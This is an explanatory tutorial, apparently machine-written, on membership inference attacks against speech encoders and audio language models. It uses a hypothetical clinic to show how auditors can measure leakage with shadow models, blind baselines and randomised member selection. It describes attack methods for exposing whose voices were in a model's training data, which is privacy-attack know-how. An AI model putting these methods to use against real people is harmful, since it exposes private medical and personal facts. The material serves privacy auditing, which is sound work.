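# Membership inference attacks with shadow models, and how to measure leakage from learned speech embeddings

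## What membership inference is, and why it matters for voice recordings

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The model being tested is the *target model*. Records in its training data are *members*, and all others are *non-members*.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Self-supervised Speech Models* (Tseng, Kao and Lee, 2022) describes how membership inference could expose a patient. A developer trains a speech model on recordings from an online clinic and releases the model, without the recordings or a patient list, for other online clinics to use. If an outsider can show that a celebrity's voice was in the training data, they learn that the celebrity used the clinic.

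Membership inference is harmful when the people in a dataset share something private. Learning that someone's voice is in a clinic's archive reveals a medical fact about them, whereas learning that it is in a collection of audiobook readings reveals little. The same applies to written records. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, note that if a model was trained on records from patients with one disease, membership reveals that a person has the disease. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace the idea to an earlier study by Homer and colleagues, who detected one person's genome in a dataset using only published statistics about that dataset. Hu and colleagues also cite a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that classes a successful membership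 inference attack as a confidentiality violation.

### What a speech encoder produces

The clinic's model is a *speech encoder*, a network that turns a sound recording into *embeddings*. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that other software can use more easily than raw sound. One example is wav2vec 2.0, which *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes as still the most widely used encoder of its type. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *wav2vec 2.0* that a first network slides along the waveform and produces one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each from 25 milliseconds of sound. A second network then recalculates every vector using the rest of the recording as context. The final vectors have 768 numbers each in the smaller version of the model and 1,024 in the larger. Ten seconds of speech produce roughly 500 of these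 vectors, called frame embeddings.

Longer recordings yield more frames, so anyone who wants to compare two recordings needs a way to get one vector from each. This step is called pooling, and its plainest form is an average. If the frame embeddings are $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the embedding of the whole recording is

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i .$$

Tseng and colleagues average the frames because they believe the average may hold more information about the speaker than single frames do. Other systems use attentive pooling, as in *Rethinking Leveraging Pre-Trained Multi-Layer Representations for Speaker Verification* (2025). The network gives each frame a weight, and the recording's vector comes from the weighted mean and standard deviation.

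wav2vec 2.0 is *self-supervised*, meaning that its first stage of training needs sound alone, without transcripts or speaker names. The training procedure hides about half of the frames. For each hidden frame the network has to pick out the true sound unit from a list that also holds 100 decoys, all from other hidden moments of the same recording. HuBERT, a self-supervised encoder by Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, replaces the picking with a prediction. A standard clustering algorithm first sorts the frames into 100 groups by their acoustics, and the network has to predict the group of each hidden frame from the sound around it. A second round repeats this with 500 groups, based on features from the network itself.

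Speaker-recognition encoders are designed to place recordings of the same person close together. In the usual method, described in *MT2KD* (2024), the network pools its frame vectors into one speaker embedding, and an extra layer on top predicts who is speaking. After training, the developer discards that layer and keeps the embeddings.

*What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs by training small models on top of each encoder's features. With features from a speaker-recognition encoder, the small model identified the right speaker 98.5% of the time, against 66.6% for the basic version of HuBERT. HuBERT did better at recognising phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, with an error rate of 5.7% against 34.1% for the speaker encoder. Speaker labels explain little of this difference, since the same speaker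 network still reached 97.6% on speakers when it was trained without labels to give matching embeddings to different snippets of one recording. It seems to matter more whether the training target belongs to a frame or to a whole recording, although the two kinds of encoder also differed in architecture and training data. An auditor should therefore not assume that both kinds retain the same traces of a training speaker.

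### The membership game

Researchers define exactly what counts as a successful attack using a game between a challenger, who trains the target model, and an adversary, who attacks it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) defines the game as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains the target model on it.
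2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population, one that the training set does not contain.
3. The challenger shows the record to the adversary and keeps the coin hidden.
4. The adversary may query the target model and draw more records from the population, and then guesses how the coin fell.
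5. The adversary wins if the guess is right.

The adversary already has the full record and is trying to learn only one bit about it, whether it was in the training data. If the population is large, an adversary who ignores the model wins about half the time, because new records look just like training records. Any success beyond that has to come from the model. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) express this success as the *membership advantage*, $2\Pr[\text{win}] - 1$, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for an adversary who never errs. Carlini and colleagues adapted their game from an earlier version in that paper.

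### Why training leaves a trace

Training reduces the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on a given record. It reduces the loss on members directly, and on non-members only to the extent that they resemble members. Yeom and colleagues define *overfitting* as the resulting gap between the average loss on fresh records and the lower average loss on training records.

An adversary can use this gap to attack a classifier. Suppose a model labels 100% of its training records correctly and 90% of fresh ones. An adversary who answers "member" whenever the model gets the label right will be correct for every member and for one non-member in ten, and so wins 55% of the games. The advantage is 0.10, the same as the gap in accuracy. Yeom and colleagues prove that the two are always equal for this attack.

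Overfitting is enough to make a model leak, but a model can also leak without it. Yeom and colleagues show this with a training procedure designed to plant membership information in a model that hardly overfits. More ordinarily, the gap between performance on training data and on new data can be small on average but large for a few records. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) calls a record memorised if a model labels it correctly after training on it but would be unlikely to do so after training on everything else. The paper argues that models may need to memorise rare cases because the data contain too few similar examples to generalise from. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) tested the idea on image collections and found that the strongly memorised pictures were a mixture of atypical, outlying and mislabelled ones.

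*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports that self-supervised encoders also memorise atypical records more, even though they have no labels to memorise. The paper measures memorisation by how closely an encoder aligns its representations of altered copies of one record, compared with encoders that never trained on that record. If this carries over to speech, the clinic's encoder would most expose patients with unusual voices, rare accents or odd recording conditions.

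The simplest attack that exploits this is the *loss-threshold attack*, which Carlini and colleagues credit to Yeom and colleagues. The adversary computes the target model's loss on the record and answers "member" if the loss is below some cut-off. Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier with 25,000 training images and 92% accuracy on new images. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the evidence of membership should have been strongest. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it labelled non-members, it was always right.

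A model has a low loss on easy images whether or not it trained on them, so a single cut-off for all records cannot tell an easy record from one the model trained on. Speech encoders add another obstacle, because someone who receives only embeddings cannot see the loss. HuBERT's loss, for instance, depends on cluster labels and a prediction layer that the embeddings do not include. Attacks on encoders mostly rely on similarities between embeddings instead, and *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (2025) notes that attacks which use an encoder's outputs directly tend to do worse.

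### Scores, thresholds and the AUC

Most attacks first give each record a *membership score*, which is meant to be higher for members than for non-members. The loss-threshold attack uses the negative of the loss as its score. The attack then calls a record a member if its score is above a *threshold*. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that the attack calls members, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it calls members. The membership advantage is the TPR minus the FPR.

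In an invented example with six recordings, the three members have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three non-members have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Threshold | Members above it | Non-members above it | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

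The *ROC curve* plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. The *AUC* is the area under that curve, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In our example, the three members and three non-members form nine pairs. The member at 0.9 scores higher than all three non-members, and the members at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. With only six recordings, this result means little, because random scores would give an AUC at least this high one time in five.

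Even with a large sample, an AUC is not a reliable measure of leakage if members and non-members sound different. In 2022, Tseng and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.94 against HuBERT and 0.92 against wav2vec 2.0 for single recordings, and above 0.99 for speakers. Their members came from the training part of LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, and their non-members from its development and test parts. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, later gave a simple classifier only acoustic measurements of LibriSpeech recordings, with no output from any speech model. It separated the training part from the test part with an AUC of 0.998. Because the two groups sound so different, the 2022 AUCs cannot count as a measure of what the encoders leaked.

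### What the test does not ask

Membership inference is easily confused with speaker recognition, because both may compare voice embeddings. A speaker-recognition system identifies who is talking. The one in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) stores embeddings from 12 to 60 seconds of speech for each enrolled person, and accepts a match when a new segment's embedding is similar enough to a stored one. It can recognize people whose voices weren't used to train the encoder. In the clinic case, the outsider already knows whose voice it is and wants to know whether the encoder's developer had it too.

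Embeddings can also reveal personal traits. Hsu and colleagues want a good speech representation to include the speaker's identity and emotion along with the words, and an employer or insurer might use such information against someone. But an encoder that reveals accent or mood will do so for any caller, whether or not their recordings were used in training. Shokri and colleagues accept that a useful model reveals things about everyone in a population, and they define the risk of contributing data as what the model reveals about members beyond that.

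Audio reconstruction is a third, more drastic attack, in which the attacker starts without the recording and tries to recover it. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026), which attacks text-to-speech models, warns that a close match between the model's output and the original speech does not by itself indicate membership. These models take a voice sample as input, and a capable one can imitate a speaker who was not in its training data.

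### Attackers and auditors

People who want to expose members and people who want to protect them can use the same test. Carlini and colleagues call it by far the most common technique for auditing the privacy of machine-learning models, partly because the alternatives require changes to the training process. The two groups differ mainly in what they know. An auditor who works with the clinic can check every guess against the list of training recordings, while an outsider without that list may have to practise on *shadow models*, which are substitutes trained on data the outsider chooses.

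The outsider wants one reliable answer about one celebrity and loses nothing if the attack fails on all the other patients, but the clinic has to know before release how often such answers would be right, and for which patients.

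## Deciding what the audit tests: recording or speaker, and what the attacker can see

An AUC from a membership audit is hard to interpret until the auditor defines what counts as a member, what the attacker can get from the model, and what the attacker knows about its training. These choices can change whether the same encoder appears to leak.

Suppose a clinic has 10 recordings from each of 400 volunteers. It picks 200 volunteers at random and trains a speech encoder on 5 randomly chosen recordings from each, for a total of 1,000. It holds back the other 1,000 recordings of these training speakers and all 2,000 recordings of the other 200 volunteers. Because the volunteers and recordings were chosen at random, the groups differ only by chance and by membership in the training data.

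### Recordings and speakers

Let $D$ be the set of recordings the target model trained on. In a *recording-level test*, a recording $x$ is a member if $x \in D$. In a *speaker-level test*, a person is a member if $D$ contains at least one recording of them, even if the attacker has never heard it.

The right test depends on which recordings the attacker is likely to have. *Hearing the Whispers* matches the recording-level test to someone who has a particular private recording, such as a leaked voice message, and the speaker-level test to a public figure who has only public recordings of their own voice. An outsider who wants to know whether a celebrity used the clinic probably has interviews, not the celebrity's calls to the clinic, so needs a speaker-level test. Chen, Zhang and Song (2023) argue in *SLMIA-SR*, a study of attacks on speaker-recognition systems, that attackers are usually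 in this position because they rarely have the exact recordings the developer used.

If a recording is a member of the training data, its speaker is a member too. But a speaker can be a member even when a particular recording is not, for example if the training data includes one of their phone calls but not their interview.

For the invented clinic, the tests compare these groups:

| Test | Members | Non-members |
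|---|---|---|
| Recording-level | 1,000 training recordings | 1,000 unseen recordings of the same 200 speakers |
| Speaker-level, attacker has other recordings | 200 training speakers, with 5 unseen recordings each | 200 unseen speakers, with 5 recordings each |
| Speaker-level, attacker has the training recordings | 200 training speakers, with their 5 training recordings each | 200 unseen speakers, with 5 recordings each |

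The auditor randomly chooses 5 of the 10 recordings from each unseen speaker. Chen and colleagues found that the measurements used in their attack change with the number of recordings per speaker, so unequal numbers alone could separate the groups.

The last two rows can give very different results. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked a speaker-recognition encoder using ten recordings of each person. The AUC was 0.959 when the encoder had trained on those ten recordings, but 0.747 when it had trained only on other recordings of the same people. An auditor who tests only with training recordings could therefore greatly overstate how much the outsider with the interviews would learn.

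Comparing the 1,000 training recordings with recordings of unseen speakers would also fail to isolate recording-level leakage, because the encoder might treat everything a training speaker says differently, including recordings it never trained on. The recording-level AUCs that Tseng and colleagues reported for HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 have this weakness, because all of their non-member recordings came from speakers outside the training data. Their member and non-member recordings also differed in sound.

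*Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features* (Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems in its tests of speech-recognition models. Its recording-level test uses the same speakers for training and non-training recordings, and its speaker-level test leaves out the training recordings.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose that the clinic's encoder gives a typical membership score of 0.8 to any recording of a training speaker, whether or not it trained on that recording, and 0.7 to recordings of unseen speakers. If the scores vary in the same way around these values, the recording-level test gives an AUC of 0.5, while the speaker-level test finds a leak. Now suppose that the encoder gives 0.8 to its training recordings and 0.7 to everything else. The recording-level test finds a leak, but an attacker who has only other recordings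 of the training speakers learns nothing. (These scores are invented too.)

Real models fall in between, and the evidence the attacker uses can change which leak looks worse. Teixeira and colleagues attacked one speech-recognition model in two ways. When they used its transcription errors and its confidence in each transcript, the AUC was 0.760 for recordings and 0.830 for speakers. When they used the model's losses, it was 0.933 for recordings and 0.821 for speakers. They attribute this to training, which reduces the loss on particular recordings without regard to who is speaking. These figures are best cases for the attacker, because the researchers trained the attack on the target model's own outputs.

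What leaks also depends on which part of the model the developer trains. In *Hearing the Whispers*, fine-tuning only the component of a text-to-speech model that generates sound tokens leaked more about recordings, while fine-tuning only the component that turns those tokens into acoustics leaked more about speakers.

### Recordings whose training labels are unknown

Some models train on recordings together with text, and the owner of a recording may not know what text the developer added. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioTrace*, study this problem in audio language models, which answer written questions about sound. Each training example there consists of a recording $a$, an instruction $q$ and a response $y$. An ordinary membership test is about one exact combination of the three. Their *file-level* test counts the recording as a member if

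$$(a, q, y) \in D \quad \text{for some } q \text{ and } y,$$

where $D$ is now the set of these combinations. The attacker needs only the recording, but without the original questions the attack is much weaker.

A self-supervised speech encoder trains on sound alone, so the file-level and recording-level tests are the same. They differ if the clinic also trains its encoder to predict transcripts or diagnoses. The attacker then needs those labels to calculate the loss, but still needs only the audio to compare embeddings.

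Chen and colleagues note that developers also tend to cut recordings into short segments for training. The auditor should decide in advance whether a file counts as a member when the encoder was trained on only part of it. If the concern is the celebrity's privacy, the file should count even if only one segment was used.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with the full weights can run the encoder on any recording, inspect its internal layers and compute gradients, which show how small changes in the input or the weights would change the output. If the developer also releases the layers used only in training, the attacker may be able to compute the loss. More access does not always help much. In experiments by Teixeira and colleagues, moving from transcripts to losses raised the recording-level AUC from 0.760 to 0.933, but adding an attack that needs gradients raised it only to 0.942.

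Many users will see only the embeddings that an interface returns. Tseng and colleagues' attack needed only these embeddings, with no knowledge of the model's architecture or training method. Their basic recording-level attack compares the frame embeddings within one recording, so an interface that returns a single pooled vector would block it. But the attacker could submit several altered copies of the recording and compare their pooled vectors. *EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) attacks image encoders this way, on the principle that an overfitted encoder gives more similar vectors to altered copies of a picture it trained on than to copies of other pictures.

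A speaker-recognition service may hide the embeddings and return only a similarity score between two voices. The attack then takes more requests but is not necessarily weaker. If the service returns embeddings, an attacker with ten recordings can request ten embeddings and compute all 45 pairwise similarities. If it returns only scores, Chen and colleagues need 54 requests to get the same information: nine to enrol voices and 45 to compare them. If the service answers only "accept" or "reject", this attack no longer works. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could then measure how much a recording must be altered to change the answer, but they did not test this.

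The attacker may also see only the output of another model built on the encoder, such as a classifier that detects hoarse voices. Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers on top of their encoders and attacked them with three methods designed for classifiers. These methods were right 47% to 55% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their own attack on an encoder's vectors reached 91.4% accuracy on one of the same image collections.

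Training data can still leak through the added classifier. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) describes an attack that detects members of the original training set from the later model's full list of scores. *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models* (2024) also concludes that speech models can leak sensitive data used only in pretraining, before any training for a specific task. The clinic therefore cannot treat a failed attack on the hoarseness classifier as evidence that its encoder is safe.

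Researchers often describe an attacker's access as "black-box" or "white-box", but they use these terms differently. Tseng and colleagues call access to embeddings black-box, while Chen and colleagues call it white-box even though their attacker never sees the weights. An audit is clearer if it lists exactly what the attacker receives. The hypothetical clinic plans to let other clinics submit recordings and receive frame embeddings, so its auditor gives the attacker the same access.

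### Releasing the encoder or releasing embeddings

Releasing an encoder can expose who was in its training data. Suppose the invented clinic instead gives a research partner a table of embeddings, one for each of its 4,000 recordings. The private fact is now who is in the table, which includes all 400 volunteers, even the 200 whose recordings the encoder never trained on.

If an attacker has the table, a copy of one of the recordings and access to the encoder, they can compute the recording's embedding and look for an identical entry. If they have a different recording of the same person, they can look for the closest entries, which works as well as the encoder recognises speakers. Neither method requires the encoder to have memorised anything, so the table would still expose volunteers even if a membership audit of the encoder gave an AUC of 0.5.

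The same distinction exists in speaker recognition. As Chen and colleagues point out, the *enrolled* speakers, whose embeddings a system stores, often weren't in its training data. Finding out who is enrolled and finding out who was in the training data are therefore separate attacks, and a clinic that plans to release an encoder and stored embeddings has to test for both.

### What the attacker knows

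Shadow models imitate the target model, so it matters how much the attacker knows about the target. Liu and colleagues varied whether the attacker knew the encoder's architecture, its training method and the kind of images it was trained on. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, the attack was right 86.2% of the time when the attacker knew none of these and 91.4% when the attacker knew all three. Knowing only one of the three added less than a percentage point, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On another dataset, knowing the training method alone helped more than knowing either of the others alone.

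The weak attacker may have done so well because these encoders had plenty of opportunity to overfit. Each had trained on only 10,000 images, for 1,600 passes through the data.

In speech recognition, using the wrong architecture for the shadow model can reduce the attack's accuracy much more. Teixeira and colleagues trained shadow models on audiobook recordings that the target model had not used. When the shadow model had the target's architecture, a recording-level attack based on loss was 86.0% accurate, with an AUC of 0.923. With a different architecture, the accuracy fell to 57.0% but the AUC only to 0.804. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so members must still have tended to score higher, but the threshold learned from the shadow model no longer suited the target.

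A mismatch in the data may matter less. Shah, Szurley and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, attacked a model trained on audiobooks. An attacker who trained a shadow model on a separate corpus of TED talks did about as well as one who had the target's training data. An attacker with other audiobook recordings had more false positives than either, possibly because that shadow model overfitted. But all these shadow models had nearly the same architecture as the target, and Chen and colleagues found that mismatched data weakened their speaker-level attack in most cases.

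Many developers start from a public encoder, the *base checkpoint*, and continue training it on their own recordings, which is called *fine-tuning*. The invented clinic, with only 1,000 training recordings, does this too. The recording-level attack in *Hearing the Whispers* assumes that the attacker knows the base checkpoint and can fine-tune a copy of it, but the speaker-level attack doesn't need the checkpoint.

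A base checkpoint also makes "non-member" ambiguous, because a recording the clinic never used may have been in the public model's training data. Sun and colleagues reduced this risk by testing models released before 2026 on recordings published in 2026. The clinic's private recordings are unlikely to have been in that training data, but public recordings that an auditor adds for comparison might have been.

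The clinic knows the architecture, the training recipe, the base checkpoint and the list of members. It can also retrain the encoder many times on different random selections from the same 400 volunteers. An outsider may be able to guess the recipe and collect similar speech, but cannot retrain on recordings they don't have. The clinic's auditor should start with an attack that uses all of the clinic's knowledge and recordings, since a failed attack is more reassuring when the attacker had those advantages. If that attack succeeds, the auditor can repeat it with shadow models trained only on public speech to estimate how much of the leak an outsider could exploit.

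## Choosing members and non-members that differ only in membership

An attack can reach a high AUC by detecting differences between members and non-members that are unrelated to training, as probably happened with LibriSpeech. The two groups may differ in source, microphone, preprocessing or date. This mismatch, called a *distribution shift*, is the most common cause of a falsely high AUC.

The hypothetical clinic could easily make this mistake. Suppose it trained its encoder on all 400 volunteers, and the auditor used newly registered patients as non-members. If the clinic replaced its microphones between recording the two groups, the attack could do well just by detecting which microphones were used.

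Speech embeddings carry traces of the recording conditions along with the voice, so an attack can easily separate members from non-members if the two groups were recorded differently. In *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures* (2023), a classifier given only speaker embeddings correctly identified which of two recording conditions a clip came from about 90% of the time. *An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations* (2020) tested embeddings designed to hold less of this information. These embeddings revealed less about the microphone and background noise, but they still revealed the room.

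Medical recordings have caused this kind of error before. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) describes wav2vec 2.0 models that learned to detect Alzheimer's disease from patients' speech in the widely used Pitt corpus. Accuracy was still 83.1% using only the interviewer's speech, apparently because background noise differed between patients and healthy speakers. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study that reached nearly 100% accuracy on the same corpus using only the silent parts. Noise can also predict membership if it differs between members and non-members.

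### Blind baselines on eight audio datasets

A *blind baseline* is a classifier that tries to separate members from non-members without using the target model. It has no access to what the model memorised, so if it does better than chance on recordings it was not trained on, the two groups must differ in something other than membership.

In March 2026, Dong and colleagues ran blind baselines alongside attacks on two audio language models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo. Both models' training data are public, so the researchers knew which recordings were members. They took 2,000 to 5,000 recordings from each of eight datasets, drawing members from the official training split and non-members from the test split.

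Their attack has the model generate text from a recording and then measures how confident the model was in each piece of that text. A logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier, combines 30 such measurements into a membership score. The blind baselines use the same kind of classifier on three sets of features:

- metadata, such as duration, file size and word count
- the words of the accompanying text
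- acoustic measurements, such as pitch, loudness and how sound energy is spread across frequencies

The table gives the AUC of each attack and each blind baseline.

| Dataset | Attack on Audio Flamingo 3 | Attack on Music Flamingo | Blind: metadata | Blind: text | Blind: acoustic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 0.938 | 0.709 | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.998 |
| GigaSpeech (mixed speech) | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.789 |
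| TED-LIUM (talks) | 0.700 | 0.689 | 0.649 | 0.857 | 0.987 |
| VoxPopuli (multilingual speech) | 0.620 | 0.681 | 0.551 | 0.603 | 0.667 |
| NSynth (musical notes) | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.527 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| CochlScene (sound scenes) | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.523 | 0.653 | 0.593 |
| SPGISpeech (financial speech) | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| Clotho (captioned sounds) | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.511 | 0.471 | 0.482 |

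On LibriSpeech, the attack's AUC of 0.938 against Audio Flamingo 3 is not clear evidence of a leak, because the acoustic baseline did better without using the model. The two sets of scores also had a correlation of 0.78. LibriSpeech's creator documented differences that may explain why the corpus's parts are so easy to separate. Each reader's audio is in only one part. The segmentation software could cut training readers' audio at any silence longer than 0.3 seconds, but test readers' audio only at silences between sentences. The maximum clip length also differed between parts.

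Dong and colleagues also compared training recordings from one dataset with training recordings from another. Both groups were members, yet pairs such as Clotho and SPGISpeech gave an AUC of 1.0.

Within SPGISpeech and within Clotho, where the blind baselines were close to 0.5, the attacks fell to between 0.489 and 0.524. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models protect individual recordings well, but a weak attack would give the same result. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned three audio language models on a random half of their recordings. On two of the models, their attack reached an AUC of at most 0.59 with generated questions about each recording, and about 0.82 with the original training questions and answers. These two models had therefore retained far more than the generated questions revealed.

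The blind AUC is also a poor guide to how much of an attack's success comes from the shift. On TED-LIUM, the acoustic baseline reached 0.987, but the attacks reached only about 0.70. On GigaSpeech, both attacks did better than every blind baseline. Their advantage could come from memorisation or from a difference that the simple baselines missed, so subtracting the blind AUC from the attack AUC does not measure the leak.

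### Replacing the voice

To find out what the models had memorised, Dong and colleagues then repeated the attack on four datasets after replacing the audio with silence, random noise or, where possible, a synthetic version. For speech, a text-to-speech system read the same words in a different voice.

On VoxPopuli, the synthetic voice reduced the AUC from 0.620 to 0.484 for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 0.681 to 0.498 for Music Flamingo. Silence and noise reduced the AUC to between 0.516 and 0.539. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models memorize the combination of a particular voice and particular words, rather than either alone.

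This conclusion depends on the four datasets being free of distribution shift. Dong and colleagues call them "relatively clean", but the acoustic baseline reached 0.667 on VoxPopuli and 0.627 on NSynth. Synthetic speech removes the original microphone and room as well as the original voice, so the AUC would also fall if the attack had relied on recording conditions. On VoxPopuli, however, the attack's scores had almost no correlation with those of the acoustic baseline (0.07 and 0.08). This favours memorisation, because the attack was probably not using the same acoustic differences. SPGISpeech and Clotho are better matched, but the attacks on them were near chance to begin with, so those results can't be used to distinguish memorisation from reliance on recording conditions.

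### Matching the groups afterwards

This problem appeared earlier in research on text models. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight datasets built to test attacks on language and image models. On all eight, a blind classifier, which does not use the model under attack, did better than the best published attack. One dataset, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 or later as non-members. At a false-positive rate of 5%, counting words identified 94.7% of the members, while the best attack identified 43.2%.

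The creators of some of these datasets had tried to remove such differences. One group chose old books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, and made sure that members and non-members had similar publication dates. But the library had changed its file format over the years, and web links in older files ended in ".htm" while those in newer files ended in ".html". Using clues like this, Das and colleagues identified 55.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, against 18.8% for the best membership inference attack. With the formatting removed, they still identified 16.6% from the words alone.

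Another dataset, LAION-MI, matched image captions so closely that members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. But its non-member captions were machine translations, and a few unusual characters appeared almost only in member captions. Speech collections could have similar differences, such as a few member recordings in an audio format the clinic stopped using years ago. Such differences would barely change a blind AUC but could let an attack identify a few members with near certainty.

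Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how much a shift between members and non-members can inflate a result. They fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. The attack's AUC was above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, but about 0.6 when they were other Biden titles chosen at random.

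### Assigning membership before training

Even and colleagues compare membership to a treatment in a medical trial. Researchers assign the treatment at random so that the patients who receive it do not differ systematically from the others. For the same reason, the clinic should choose the training recordings at random before training begins.

The clinic has already done this with its volunteers and their recordings. It can also balance the groups. For the speaker-level test, it could pair volunteers of similar age, sex, accent and clinic site, and pick one of each pair at random for training. For the recording-level test, if each volunteer made two recordings at each of five visits (another invented detail), the clinic can pick one recording from each visit at random for training. Members and non-members then include the same speakers, visits and microphones in equal numbers.

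Drawing members and non-members from the same speakers makes the recording-level test harder. Teixeira and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies reported better results partly because all their non-members came from speakers who were not in the training data. Drawing both from the same visits makes the test harder still, because a non-member recorded minutes after a member may sound almost identical to it. The test will then detect only what the encoder memorized about a specific recording, and miss what it memorized about the visit as a whole.

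Random assignment can still produce unequal groups by chance, especially with only 200 speakers in each. It also cannot correct for changes the clinic later makes to the files. If the clinic trims silence from its training recordings and stores only the trimmed versions, the auditor has to trim the non-member recordings in the same way.

### Removing duplicates

If a recording is in the archive twice, one copy may end up in the training data and the other among the non-members. The encoder has then trained on a supposed non-member, which makes the attack look worse than it is. If a share $d$ of the non-members are copies of members and have the same spread of scores as members, the measured AUC is

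$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-d)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} + 0.5\,d .$$

With $d = 0.1$, a true AUC of 0.80 is measured as 0.77. For the speaker-level test, the equivalent mistake is registering one patient under two names.

The clinic should remove duplicates before it assigns membership, because removing them only from the non-members afterwards can make the two groups differ. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) ran a blind classifier that counts words on text from the Pile, a large public collection with a random split between training and test data. On GitHub code, its AUC was 0.507. Other researchers had removed test documents that overlapped too much with the training data. The AUC on the code was 0.679 after moderate removal and 0.860 after strict removal, because the remaining documents were mostly unusual.

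Exact copies are easy to find by comparing the files, but finding compressed or shortened copies requires comparing the audio itself. If the clinic wants to keep several versions of a recording, it can assign them all to training or all to the non-members.

### Running a blind baseline

After random assignment, a blind baseline should have an AUC near 0.5. If the AUC is clearly higher, something probably went wrong, perhaps in how the clinic stored or processed the files. The auditor should therefore run the baseline on the exact files that the attack will use. Useful features for the clinic's recordings include duration, file size, loudness, background noise in the pauses, and the date and site of the recording. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) provide ready-made blind baselines for images, video and audio in *FiMMIA*, and urge researchers to run them before publishing a new test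 set.

The auditor has to train the baseline on some speakers and test it on others. In the speaker-level test, all of a person's recordings have the same label. A classifier trained on some of them could label the rest correctly by recognising the voice, even if the groups are perfectly matched. Das and colleagues saw a similar effect with books. Their blind AUC on one dataset fell from 0.914 to 0.803 when they put all of each author's books in either the training set or the test set. The auditor should split the speakers in the same way when training the attack model.

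Sun and colleagues ran three blind baselines on their 1,285 recordings, which they had assigned at random. Accuracy was 51.3% from pitch and duration, 52.8% from the words, and 53.3% from the first-stage features of wav2vec 2.0. Each baseline had about 640 test recordings, so chance alone would typically move its accuracy by about two percentage points, and it is not surprising that the highest of the three was 53.3%.

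A blind AUC near 0.5 rules out only the differences that this classifier could find with these features. Meeus and colleagues stress that a stronger classifier might find more. The AUC can also hide a few obvious members, as in LAION-MI, so the auditor should check how many members the blind classifier identifies at a very low false-positive rate. A high blind AUC means that the attack's AUC cannot be used to measure leakage, but the encoder may still leak.

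### Running the attack on an encoder that never trained on the data

The auditor can also run the same attack on a control encoder trained on none of the recordings. This encoder cannot have memorised them, so any success beyond chance must come from other differences between the members and non-members. Unlike a blind baseline, this check covers any difference the attack can exploit, including ones the auditor did not think of.

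Sun and colleagues tested confidence-based scores on the same two models before fine-tuning them on the member recordings. The AUCs were between 0.484 and 0.499, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. After fine-tuning, scores of this kind reached about 0.82 with the original questions, so a pre-existing difference between members and non-members is unlikely to explain the leak.

The obvious control for the clinic is the base checkpoint, the public encoder that it fine-tuned. If the audit carelessly used new patients as non-members, the attack might have an AUC of 0.90 against the clinic's encoder and 0.88 against the base checkpoint (both numbers are invented). This would show that the attack was mostly detecting microphones or some other difference between the groups. A network with random weights can serve as a further control, since its output still depends on the sound it receives.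 If the attack succeeds against that network too, the groups clearly differ in more than membership.

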